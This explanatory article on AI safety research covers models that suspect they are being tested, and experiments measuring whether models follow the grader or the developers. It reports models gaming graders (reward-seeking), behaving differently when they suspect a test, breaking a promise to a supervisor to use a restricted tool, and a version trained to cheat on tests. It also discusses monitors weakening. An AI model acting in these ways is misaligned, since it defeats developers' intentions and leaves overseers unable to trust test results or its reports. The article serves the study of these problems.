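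Suppose a model takes 500 tests, suspects it is being tested in 480 of them, and never misbehaves. If the tests are independent, n tests without misbehaviour give a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) on the true rate of misbehaviour. This limit is 0.6% for all 500 tests and 14% for the 20 in which the model suspected nothing. The 0.6% limit applies to real use only if suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour, or if the model suspects a test about as often in real use.

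When models suspect they are being tested, a test can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose model A breaks rules in 1% of cases whether or not it suspects a test, while model B never breaks them when it suspects a test but does in 5% of other cases. If both suspect a test in 96% of the test cases, B looks safer because it breaks rules in 0.2% of them, compared with 1% for A. In real use, when neither suspects a test, B breaks rules five times as often as A.

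Suspicions are also hard to count, because a model may act on one without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research behind the institute's article, find that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. A more direct approach is to keep the task the same, change how the model believes it will be judged, and see whether its behaviour changes.

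### Whose preferences does a model follow?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with models from OpenAI. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developers. We can tell the two apart only in cases where the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

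Stating in the prompt that users and the grader prefer different things doesn't work well, because models may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style that users, not the grader, were said to prefer. The researchers picked such transcripts as examples, so they don't show how common this is. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the models further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that describe the preferences as facts.

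They trained two copies of each model. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers coding style f and the developers prefer its opposite, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the developers prefer f)

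If the copies have learned the preferences equally well, a model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the developers has a negative gap. Results from a single copy would be harder to interpret, because exposure to many documents about a coding style could make the model use that style more, regardless of who prefers it. Comparing two copies largely removes that effect.

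The models were checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, so they aren't the o3 released to the public. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints followed the grader more as reinforcement learning continued. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In this test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't complete its task without it. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise in roughly 300 attempts.

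| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believes graders reward honesty, the late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one, breaking its promise 9% of the time against 24%. But it breaks its promise more than twice as often as the early one when the model believes they reward completion. The better checkpoint therefore depends on what the model believes about its grader, which an ordinary honesty test doesn't vary.

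To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified which party each version had learned to please. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version to cheat on tests. Its mean grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

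The rise during training may not be general, since the evidence for it so far comes mainly from one training run at OpenAI. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a blogger's course project, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and the OpenAI model differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why the results differ.

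### Can more varied training make things worse?

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) offers a theory of why traits spread during reinforcement learning. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as following the grader. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at first, if training was diverse enough.

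In a simpler invented example, training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that earns reward in that round's environment. Each habit works in only one environment and starts with a weight of 1. Following the grader works in every environment but starts at 0.001, so its weight after 20 rounds is about 1,050. If all the rounds use the same environment, the habit that works there reaches a weight of over a million and dominates. If each round uses a different environment, each habit's weight doubles only once, to 2, and following the grader has by far the most weight.

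This differs from CoinRun, where more variety improved the agents' goals because running to the end of the new levels no longer earned the reward. No graded task can make following the grader go unrewarded, because the grader determines the reward. More varied tasks can remove narrow habits, but they leave two general strategies, doing what the developers intend and doing what the grader rewards. Both score equally well except when the grader makes a mistake, and then training rewards the model that follows the grader.
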